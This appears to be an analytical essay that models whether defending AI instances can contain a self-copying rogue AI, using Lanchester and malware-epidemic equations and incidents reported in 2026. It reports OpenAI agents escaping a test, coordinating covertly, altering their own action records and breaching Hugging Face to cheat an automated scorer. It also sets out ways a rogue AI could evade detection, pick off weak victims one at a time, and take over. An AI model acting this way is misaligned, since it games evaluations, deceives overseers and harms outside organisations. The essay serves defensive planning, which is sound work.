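Here ξ is the rate at which the malware spreads from infected to vulnerable units, and η is the rate at which patched units pass the patch on to the others. The last term in each of Blue's equations divides Blue's combat losses among the groups in proportion to their size. Adding the three equations gives dB/dt = −rR, as in the ordinary square law. The malware reduces the losses that Blue inflicts but doesn't destroy any Blue units.

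Leaving combat losses aside, the number of infected units grows as long as ξS is greater than ηP. An outbreak therefore cannot take off if enough units already have the patch, however many units the army has. When the malware and the patch spread equally fast, infections peak at time

t = ln[S₀(S₀ + I₀) / (P₀(P₀ + I₀))] / (2ξB₀)

If 1 of 1,000 units is infected and 50 are patched at the start, and both rates are 0.005, the number of infected units peaks after about 0.6 time units. If both rates are 100 times lower, it peaks after 59.

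Schramm and Gaver include a rule for when an analyst must model the malware's spread explicitly. Yildiz, who builds on their work, describes the problem as one of timing. The epidemic equations are needed only when the spread and the battle take comparable amounts of time. If the malware spreads much faster than the battle progresses, it either decides the battle or disappears before it can affect it, and the details of its spread make no difference. If it spreads much more slowly, the battle ends first.

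A simpler calculation works when the attack is practically instantaneous. If Blue's kill rate drops from b to b′ while its numbers fall from B₁ to B₂, and then returns to b, the attack reduces Blue's strength by (b − b′)(B₁² − B₂²).

Yildiz's own examples let malware infect either side. In one, two identical forces of 1,000 units would destroy each other completely without malware, but one side starts with a single infected unit. The malware spreads ten times as fast as the patch and cuts an infected unit's kill rate by 90 per cent. The uninfected side wins, with about 700 units left by a rough calculation. Starting with 50 or 500 infected units instead of one hardly changes the result, because the malware reaches nearly every unit on that side early in the battle anyway.

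For the same reason, the patch rate matters more than the spread rate in his examples. A side with 13 per cent more units wins when both sides start with one infection. It loses that advantage if its patch rate falls by about 45 per cent, but it still wins narrowly if the malware among its units spreads 160 times as fast. This depends on the malware already being fast. If the malware needed most of the battle to spread, slowing it further would help a great deal.

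Draeger and Öttl (2018), in *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, extended the model and ran it 7,150 times for each combination of abilities they wanted to compare. They chose force sizes, kill rates, malware properties and starting times at random. Their measure of the outcome is Blue's survivors minus Red's, on a scale where the largest possible force is 1:

| Blue's position without malware | Neither side uses malware | Both sides use it | Only Blue uses it |
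| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Weaker | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.28 |

Malware shrinks the average gap between the stronger and the weaker side by about a tenth when both sides use it, and by about a quarter when only the weaker side does. Draeger and Öttl stress that malware reversed the result in a significant fraction of battles, but the averages show that the weaker side usually still lost.

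They also found that the most aggressive malware is not always the best choice for an attacker. If infections peak before the fighting starts, the enemy has time to repair its units. Patching early can also hurt the defender, if it slows the outbreak just enough to move its peak into the battle. These timing effects probably hold more widely, but the averages depend on the ranges Draeger and Öttl chose. For example, they drew the exponents p and q independently between 0 and 3, so in half of their battles numbers matter less than under the linear law.

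In these models, the malware weakens armies that are also shooting at each other, and the physical fighting decides who wins. An infected tank still belongs to its own side, so the army that released the malware gains no tanks. None of this work describes a contest between two AI workforces, where a rogue AI adds a member to its force each time it copies itself.

### Two illustrations of a copying opponent

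The two cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. In both, a rogue AI has R copies, each of which would produce g new ones per day if nobody interfered. B defending instances hunt the copies and suffer no losses. The growth rate of 0.1 per day, at which the copies would double in about a week without interference, is an assumption.

In the first case, defenders have to search. The copies are scattered over N machines, no more than one to a machine, and each defending instance can check s machines a day and remove any copy it finds. A machine picked at random has a chance R/N of holding a copy, so the defenders remove sBR/N copies per day:

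dR/dt = gR − sBR/N = (g − sB/N)R

The number of copies shrinks only if B is greater than gN/s. With a million machines, 50 checks per instance per day and growth of 0.1 per day, the threshold is 2,000 instances. At that size, the defenders check a tenth of all the machines each day, which just offsets the growth. Starting from 10,000 copies, the hunt goes as follows:

| Defending instances | Daily growth rate of the rogue AI | Copies after 30 days | Days until one copy is left |
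| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +10% | 201,000 | – |
| 1,000 | +5% | 44,800 | – |
| 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 | – |
| 2,100 | −0.5% | 8,600 | 1,842 |
| 3,000 | −5% | 2,230 | 184 |
| 4,000 | −10% | 500 | 92 |

If the rogue AI couldn't copy itself, doubling the number of defenders would halve the length of the hunt. Because it can, the first 2,000 defending instances only offset its copying, and the length of the hunt depends on how many more there are. Going from 2,100 to 2,200 instances, an increase of less than 5 per cent, cuts the hunt from five years to two and a half.

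In the second case, defenders always know where to find the next copy. Each instance removes k copies per day, however many there are:

dR/dt = gR − kB

The rogue AI now shrinks only if it has fewer than kB/g copies. If 100 instances each remove ten copies a day, they remove 1,000 a day, and the threshold is 10,000 copies. They eliminate a rogue AI that starts with 5,000 copies in seven days, and one that starts with 9,000 in 23 days. If it starts with 11,000, it grows every day and has about 30,000 copies after a month.

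A small lead grows in this case, as it does when numbers compound in Lanchester's model, but for a different reason. The gap between R and the threshold grows at the rate g, whether R starts above or below it, because each copy that defenders remove would have made others. In Lanchester's model, the lead grows because the winning side keeps more of its own units firing. The number of defenders needed here is gR₀/k, so a rogue AI that starts with twice as many copies requires twice as many defenders, not √2 times as many.

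A real hunt would probably combine the two cases, with plenty of known targets at first and a long search for the last few. Like a soldier who has to search before he can shoot, an instance then spends N/(sR) days finding each copy and 1/k days removing it. The copies then decline only if

B > gN/s + gR/k

The defenders need the sum of the two thresholds, which for 10,000 copies and the figures above is 2,000 instances for searching plus 100 for removal. As the copies become fewer, the number needed for removal falls towards zero, but searching still takes 2,000. A force that can easily remove thousands of known copies may therefore never get rid of the last few dozen.

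The search threshold can change. If defenders can secure the machines they have checked, N falls and the search becomes easier, much as patched units slow the malware in Schramm and Gaver's model. N rises if the rogue AI breaks into networks that nobody is searching.

### Why early action counts

When defenders can aim, a short delay can make them lose the contest. If the 100 instances that could eliminate 5,000 copies in a week started a week later, they would face slightly more than 10,000 copies and never catch up.

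When defenders have to search, the threshold does not depend on the number of copies, so a delay only makes the hunt longer. With 3,000 instances, each day of delay adds two days to the hunt, because the copies grow twice as fast before it as they shrink during it.

Chance, which these equations leave out, strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose only 1,000 instances are searching, half the threshold. Each copy then makes a new one at a rate of 0.1 per day, and defenders find each copy at a rate of 0.05 per day. If these events happen at random, the defenders have an even chance of eliminating a rogue AI that starts with one copy, because they may catch it before it spreads. If it starts with ten, they need the same luck with each of the ten and its descendants, so the chance falls to about one in 1,000.

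Defenders cannot act before they know that something is wrong. Schramm and Dimitrov (2012), in *Differential Equation Models for Sharp Threshold Dynamics*, model malware that spreads unhindered until it infects one of a number of monitored machines, which they call sentinels, and one of these detects it. Only then does anyone distribute a patch. If m of N machines are sentinels, I machines are infected, and an infected sentinel has a chance α of missing the malware in a given round, the chance of detection in that round is

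1 − α^(Im/N)

Suppose one round is a day, infections grow by 10 per cent a day from a single machine, and an infected sentinel has an even chance of noticing. If one machine in 100 is a sentinel, the defenders have an even chance of detecting the outbreak within 25 days, when it has reached about 11 machines. If only one in 1,000 is a sentinel, they need 48 days for the same chance, and by then the outbreak has reached about 100 machines, roughly ten times as many.

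This model assumes that malware is as likely to land on a sentinel as on any other machine. A rogue AI that could recognise monitored machines would avoid them and grow larger before anyone noticed.

### What limits growth

No opponent can keep doubling every week for long. Each copy needs computing power, and a large model will not run on most of the machines a worm could infect. A rogue AI could rent suitable hardware if it had money, or hijack it using stolen passwords or software flaws. It may also run out of easy targets, so g falls as the number of copies grows.

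Suppose these limits allow at most K copies, and growth slows steadily as the number approaches K. The growth term becomes gR(1 − R/K), and this changes both illustrations. When defenders search with fewer instances than the threshold requires, the number of copies no longer rises without end but settles at

K(1 − sB/(gN))

If K is 50,000, 1,000 searching instances, half the threshold, hold the rogue AI to 25,000 copies. Below the threshold, the reduction in the final number of copies is proportional to the number of searching instances.

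When defenders can aim, a low enough limit on the rogue AI's size removes the danger of starting too late. The rogue AI grows fastest at half its maximum size, K, where it adds gK/4 copies per day. If K is 50,000, that is 1,250 copies per day, so 125 defending instances that each remove ten copies per day could hold it steady at that point, and more than 125 would eliminate it whatever its size. Halving K halves the number of defenders needed, so cutting off hardware, money or access can do as much as adding defenders.

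### The return of Emotet

Criminals have long run botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and police have sometimes removed one almost completely. Emotet was malware that spread mainly through infected emails, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police forces from eight countries took over the servers that controlled the network. They redirected the infected computers to their own servers and sent them a file that deleted the malware in April.

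Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on computers it already controlled, so Emotet's operators did not need a surviving copy. By March 2022, Emotet had gathered about 130,000 machines, according to the network company Lumen. Reaching that number from a single machine would have required average growth of only about 10 per cent a day, and with TrickBot's help Emotet must have started from many.

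In the illustrations, a rogue AI with no copies left stays at zero, since only existing copies can make new ones. Emotet could come back because people outside the network still had its code and a way to install it. By seizing Emotet's control servers, the police could also reach every infected machine that reported to those servers, without searching for each one. Defenders would not have this advantage against a rogue AI whose copies need no central server.

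## Does a large defender workforce gain a squared advantage over a dispersed rogue AI?

The case for a squared advantage is that legitimate organisations with X times as much computing power as a rogue AI can run X times as many instances, which makes them X² times as strong under the square law. With a lead of 100 to 1, each rogue instance would have to be 10,000 times as effective as a defending one to make the fight even.

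The first step holds if computing power gives both sides labour of similar quality. The second holds only if most of the defenders can engage, they can find the rogue instances, the instances they remove stay removed, and they know for certain what they have removed. Each side must also wear down the other.

Nobody has yet had to fight a rogue AI of this kind. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), Sourbut wrote that AI agents had already broken out of their own confinement and into other organisations' systems, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. Most of the attacks reported in 2026 came from people using AI agents. In the campaigns described in The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), software planned and carried out the steps, but people chose the targets and oversaw the runs.

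The main exception came in July, when several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of at least four more incidents that year in which OpenAI's AI hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being instructed to.

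### What computing power buys

Sulmeyer expects AI agents to relieve the shortage of experts that has held back cyber operations, and the attacks of 2026 support him, at least on quantity. Many of the attackers used ARTEX, a free network security testing program that directs AI agents through an intrusion. One group, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, had its agents try to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, the separate areas that a cloud service gives its customers. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Another group, based in China, targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

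That is a success rate below 5 per cent, so the labour was plentiful but not necessarily very good. The American cybersecurity agency CISA likewise found that these tools use familiar methods to exploit familiar flaws, but work faster and against more organisations at once.

AI has also sped up defence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI sorted the company's security alerts and flagged the break-in. AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

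But Hugging Face could not use the models it tried first. The records contained real attack commands, and the commercial models' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines. More copies of a blocked model would not have helped, so defenders cannot always use the computing power in legitimate hands as labour, although providers could fix this particular problem by giving vetted defenders wider access.

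Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. If n copies judge the same evidence, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent judges:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, which is only an illustration, 1,000 copies are worth about ten independent judges.

Copies can share strengths as well. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the July incident and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board. They also found that after one agent discovered a way to reach Hugging Face's data, hundreds were using it within hours (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Defending instances could share a new way of spotting intruders just as fast.

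Ten times the computing power can run ten times as many instances, or the same number thinking ten times as long. OpenAI had let some of its agents reason at far greater length than its customers can. Under the square law, longer thinking would have to raise the kill rate a hundredfold to be worth as much as the extra instances, though it may be the only option for a problem that no number of instances could solve by thinking briefly. The first premise therefore looks sound for routine work, such as reading logs and closing accounts, but less so for the hardest problems.

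### How much of the workforce can engage

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends easing one limit, the need for people to approve each removal. ("Super Intelligence" is the bureau's name for AI.) It advises organisations to set up their systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review the action afterwards. But it also warns that attackers can hide instructions in the material an AI tool reads, and says that no internal system that reads untrusted outside information should be able to change system settings without human validation. A defending AI that reads an intruder's traffic is surely such a system. An organisation might satisfy both recommendations by letting the AI take only a few easily reversed actions, such as disconnecting one machine, but that would also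 limit what the AI could do against a serious attack.

Divided ownership is harder to fix. In July, Hugging Face could see the intrusion but did not know that the agents behind it belonged to OpenAI, which could have stopped them if it had known what they were doing. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the last action on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed its data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. OpenAI therefore contributed nothing to the defence during the attack, despite its computing power.

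Legal limits divide the workforce further. A security company can generally act only on its own systems and its clients', and a police force only in its own country. A rogue AI can ignore both limits. Lohn's review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists defenders' heavier bureaucracy among nine arguments that favour attackers. But its nine arguments for defenders include their greater number and attackers' lack of legitimacy. A legitimate organisation can ask a hosting company to close an account, or ask a court to order it, whereas a rogue AI has to steal access or deceive someone into granting it.

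Most AI instances also have other work to do. Their owners might reassign them in an emergency, but probably not to defend a stranger's network. For these reasons, most of the world's AI labour is unlikely to be able to engage one rogue AI at the same time, unless governments and companies have agreed on it beforehand.

### Finding the instances

According to the FBI, AI agents leave traces such as rapid bursts of traffic, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found credentials. Some attackers using the AI attack tool ARTEX did not rename it, so the word "artex" appeared in their traffic. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that Censys, an internet-scanning company, found 1,465 exposed consoles for running ARTEX, many of them on rented hosting.

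These are mostly the traces of careless or hurried attackers. An agent that wants to avoid notice can easily change a name. It can also slow down, but an instance that works at a tenth of its speed does only about a tenth of the damage.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were harder to locate. They worked from a large number of short-lived computing environments and kept moving the points they controlled the intrusion from. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from decoy activity. The FBI published about 100 internet addresses linked to recent attacks, but warned that cloud companies reassign addresses, so some may now belong to harmless users, whom a defender would cut off by blocking the whole list.

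The best evidence against this premise comes from inside OpenAI, which owned the machines and could in principle have read everything. Its agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, sent 70,000 messages through it, and altered records of their own actions. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the staff running the test. The company has since extended its monitoring and admits that some early signs could have led to a quicker response.

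Hugging Face detected the same attack within days and could then collect the attacker's actions in a single log and analyse them together. The real-target share may therefore be tiny before the first alarm and quite high afterwards, at least in a network whose owner keeps good records.

### Making removals last

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the exposed credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. A defender that replaces everything an intruder might have touched does not need to assess what was actually damaged. This works for one company's network but is far too expensive for the whole internet.

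Outside a single network, removal is much less reliable. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still distributing it in November. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some of the consoles belonged to researchers and security testers. The takedown clearly did not stop the spread, though it probably did not cause the increase, since news of the attacks must have attracted new users.

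ARTEX is a poor guide in one respect, because it is an ordinary program that almost any computer can run, whereas a large AI model needs hardware that defenders can take away. Even then, defenders cannot confirm that every stored copy of the model is gone.

### Whether the defenders lose anything

Even if the other premises hold, numbers compound only if the rogue AI's instances also remove defenders. The reports on the 2026 attacks describe very little of this. Attackers sought credentials, data and access to cloud accounts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. None of these attacks depended on disabling a defending instance, which fits the CNA finding that intruders are better off leaving defenders alone.

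The best argument for mutual attrition is that AI defenders are valuable targets. According to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, an attacker who takes over an AI security monitor in effect gains access to the whole network. A rogue AI under heavy pressure might also start to fight back, because an instance that expects to be removed within the hour risks little by revealing itself. In that case, the defenders' advantage would begin to compound only when the rogue AI was already losing and they needed the extra advantage least.

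This premise is the weakest. If it fails, the defenders are like the hunters culling deer, and their numerical advantage does not compound.

### A lead of 100 to 1

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the two sides do wear each other down. Legitimate organisations run 100,000 defending instances against 1,000 rogue ones, and the kill rates are equal. A tenth of the defenders can engage at a time, so the deployable fraction μ is 0.1. One candidate in 1,000 is a real rogue instance, so the real-target share σ is 0.001, and the defenders cannot tell which removals have worked. The parity equations of Atkinson and colleagues then give:

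| Conditions, added one at a time | Defenders needed per rogue instance |
| --- | --- |
| Square law without handicaps | 1 |
| Only a tenth of the defenders can engage at a time | 2.3 |
| They cannot confirm removals | 3.2 |
| Only one candidate in 1,000 is real | 103 |

In the open, outnumbering the AI 100 to 1 would make the defenders 10,000 times as strong. Hiding divides that advantage by 1,000, the lack of damage assessment divides it by 2, and the narrow front divides it by about 5.3. Together they reduce the advantage by a factor of about 10,500, so the fight is roughly even.

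Other assumptions give very different answers. Starting again from 103 and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Defenders needed per rogue instance |
| --- | --- |
| Half the defenders can engage at a time | 52 |
| One candidate in 100 is real | 32 |
| Reliable information guides 1 per cent of the defenders' actions | 22 |
| The nine-tenths who are waiting never join in | 447 |

A little good information helps the defenders more here than putting five times as many of them in the front line. The last row matters because, under the formula, waiting defenders replace losses. Instances that belong to another company may never do so, in which case only the tenth that can engage counts.

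All of these figures assume that rogue instances find and remove defenders as effectively as the square law requires. If they leave the defenders alone, the defenders cannot lose in Lanchester's sense, and parity is irrelevant. The same 100,000 defenders then have a comfortable advantage. Suppose the rogue instances are scattered over a million machines and each of the 10,000 engaged defenders checks 50 machines a day. If the rogue AI does not copy itself, the defenders reduce it to a single instance in 14 days. If the number of copies would otherwise grow by 10 per cent a day, the defenders need 17 days.

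Doubling the workforce cuts those times to seven and eight days. So this rogue AI, which would be an even match for the defenders in a war of mutual attrition, lasts less than three weeks when the defenders hunt it. Numbers give the defenders less of an advantage in the hunt than the X² argument supposes, but the defenders also need a much smaller advantage to succeed.

### Three places to look

The handicaps depend on where the rogue AI is running. The shares in this table are guesses, chosen only to show how much the setting could matter. The last column again assumes mutual attrition and equal kill rates.

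| Setting | Defenders able to engage | Candidates that are real | Actions guided by information | Defenders needed per rogue instance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitored network | 50% | 1% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Rented computing power at known providers | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 10 |
| The whole internet | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 224 |

The square law comes closest to applying within a single monitored network, where the owner can see most of what happens, is allowed to act on any machine and can check the results. If intruders tried to disable the defending instances one by one, a larger defending force would lose fewer instances for each intruder it removed. But the owner may not need to fight the intruders. Hugging Face's team ended the July attack, which involved about 700 agents, by cutting network access, and this would have worked just as well against 70 agents or 7,000.

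When a rogue AI runs on rented computing power, the conflict resembles a series of duels along a full front, where extra defenders can't join in, so it is closer to the linear law. A provider knows which account is using each machine and who pays for it, so it has far fewer places to search than a defender on the open internet. But it can act only on its own machines, and it has a limited number of staff and AI instances to decide which customers to cut off. A million defending instances at other companies don't add to that number. If the rogue AI opens an account with another provider, it faces that provider's own limited group of defenders. Providers could let more defenders contribute by agreeing to share warnings and act on each other's evidence.

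They would also have to avoid closing the accounts of innocent customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to the rogue AI, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 10,900 accounts, and about 11 in 12 of them would belong to innocent customers. Checking each one would take labour, and closing them all without checking would anger many paying customers.

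A search of the whole internet resembles unaimed fire. The defenders find rogue instances at a rate proportional to how many there are, and the remaining instances can hide on any machine the defenders cannot inspect. If the rogue AI also attacks defenders whose location it knows, the fight follows Deitchman's guerrilla model, in which the outcome depends on the square of the defenders' starting number, but their advantage does not compound. If the rogue AI does not attack the defenders, the conflict is a one-sided search.

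Clues help the defenders most in this setting. Without any guided action, the 224 in the last row becomes about 10,000. The defenders would do better than a blind search by looking for things a large model cannot easily do without, such as powerful chips, electricity and someone to pay for them. Each of these narrows the set of candidates.

### One weak victim at a time

Defenders can outnumber a rogue AI overall and still be outnumbered where it attacks. Suppose the 100,000 defending instances are split evenly among 10,000 organisations that don't help one another. If the rogue AI sends all 1,000 of its instances against one organisation, it outnumbers the ten defenders there by 100 to 1, the same ratio by which defenders outnumber it worldwide.

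With aimed fire and equal kill rates, a rogue AI with 1,000 instances would lose less than one instance on average while beating ten organisations of ten defenders each, one after another. Its strength under the square law is 1,000², or one million. The defenders' 10,000 organisations have a combined strength of 10,000 × 10², also one million, so the rogue AI would be evenly matched against all of them if it could always fight them one at a time.

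The rogue AI does not need to go that far. Lohn's review lists the choice of victim, timing and objective among attackers' advantages. A few badly defended organisations with good hardware might be enough. If each of ten victims had room for 20 copies, the rogue AI would gain 200 instances and lose one. It would not have to disable the defending instances if it could get past them.

If each instance can remove one opponent a day, 100 rogue instances would overcome ten defenders in about two and a half hours, so help that arrives the next morning would be too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The company has since improved its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

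The defenders can prevent this without bringing everyone together. If they keep 1 per cent of their workforce, or 1,000 instances, ready to help any organisation under attack, the victim will have slightly more defenders than the rogue AI has attackers. But the organisations must give the reserve access to their systems in advance, because there will be no time to negotiate during an attack. They also have to trust the reserve, since anyone who took it over could enter every network it protects.

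This example assumes that every attack is a surprise. But the first victims may find out how the rogue AI gets in and warn the others, after which the same method will work less often. A rogue AI that attacks many weak victims gains machines, but it also gives defenders more evidence. Its best chance is probably to take what it needs from a few victims and then stop attacking.

### Whose side the numbers are on

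In his Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky argues the reverse of the X² argument, that the numerical advantage could belong to the AIs. He estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel. They could earn money and buy hardware to run still more copies, perhaps billions. He thinks that many AIs could defeat humanity even if each was no more capable than a skilled person.

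He also answers the objection that people could switch the machines off. AI systems might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or convince a company that its servers were doing useful work. Even a small amount of property that nobody could shut down might house a huge population of AIs.

Other AI systems could be used against rogue AIs, and Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many fears about AI. He thinks it fails if AI systems around the world, including the ones we were relying on for help, share goals that conflict with ours and work together. His argument depends mostly on that assumption. In the X² argument, every instance running on legitimate machines is a defender, while Karnofsky considers what would happen if many were not.

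A few defections would greatly reduce the defenders' advantage. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 defending instances joined the 1,000 rogue ones, the defenders' numerical lead would drop from 100 to 1 to about 50 to 1. Under the square law, they would lose three-quarters of their advantage in strength. Destroying the same 1,000 defenders would reduce the numerical lead only to 99 to 1.

The July incident gives some support to this worry. About 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board took part in an attack that OpenAI had not told them to make. They joined gradually, and the reason METR found most often in their recorded reasoning was curiosity about how the scorer worked. Copies of one model may therefore misbehave together, which makes a single developer's instances an unreliable reserve.

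These agents, however, were working on nearly impossible tasks without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary defending instance would behave. They also did not upset the balance of power, and Hugging Face successfully used a model from a different developer to investigate the attack. A workforce of models from several developers would be less likely to defect all at once, although this precaution would also fail if all the models coordinated, as Karnofsky assumes.

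The view that legitimate organisations would prevail also rests on advantages besides numbers. They can build data centres openly, write the software that everyone uses, and fix its flaws before a rogue AI finds them. According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues think AI could begin to reverse the attackers' current advantage by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* why extra labour might help attackers first and defenders later. In their account, when both armies grow, the invader gains at first because it can send more soldiers through the gaps in a thinly held border. Once the defender has enough soldiers to hold the whole border, there are no gaps left. Similarly, better tools for finding software flaws first help attackers find the ones that defenders have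 missed, until the defenders have found them all.

A simple calculation shows how much a lead in labour could matter here. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, both sides search it at random, and the defenders fix every flaw they find. Let x be the average number of times the attacker comes across each flaw, and suppose the defenders put in k times as much effort. The attacker then knows of this many flaws that the defenders have not fixed:

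1,000 × (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−kx)

| Attacker's search effort (x) | Usable flaws if defenders make the same effort | Usable flaws if defenders make ten times the effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 86 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 239 | 3 |
| 1 | 233 | fewer than 1 |
| 3 | 47 | fewer than 1 |

A tenfold lead hardly helps the defenders when neither side has searched much, but it leaves the attacker with almost nothing once both have searched thoroughly. At x = 1, ten times the effort cuts the number of usable flaws by a factor of about 8,000, far more than the hundredfold advantage that the square law would give. This effect doesn't require either side to lose units. If legitimate organisations have a great lead in AI labour, they may gain more by using that labour to repair software than to hunt rogue instances.

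This calculation favors the defenders. It assumes that each search is independent, whereas copies of one model may all miss the same flaw. That does no harm if the rogue AI misses it too, but a rogue AI built on a different model might find it immediately. The calculation also assumes that a flaw is fixed once a defender finds it, although many owners install updates late or never. If the owners of one machine in 20 never install them, a rogue AI searching a million machines will find 50,000 still open to attack, no matter how many flaws the defenders have found.
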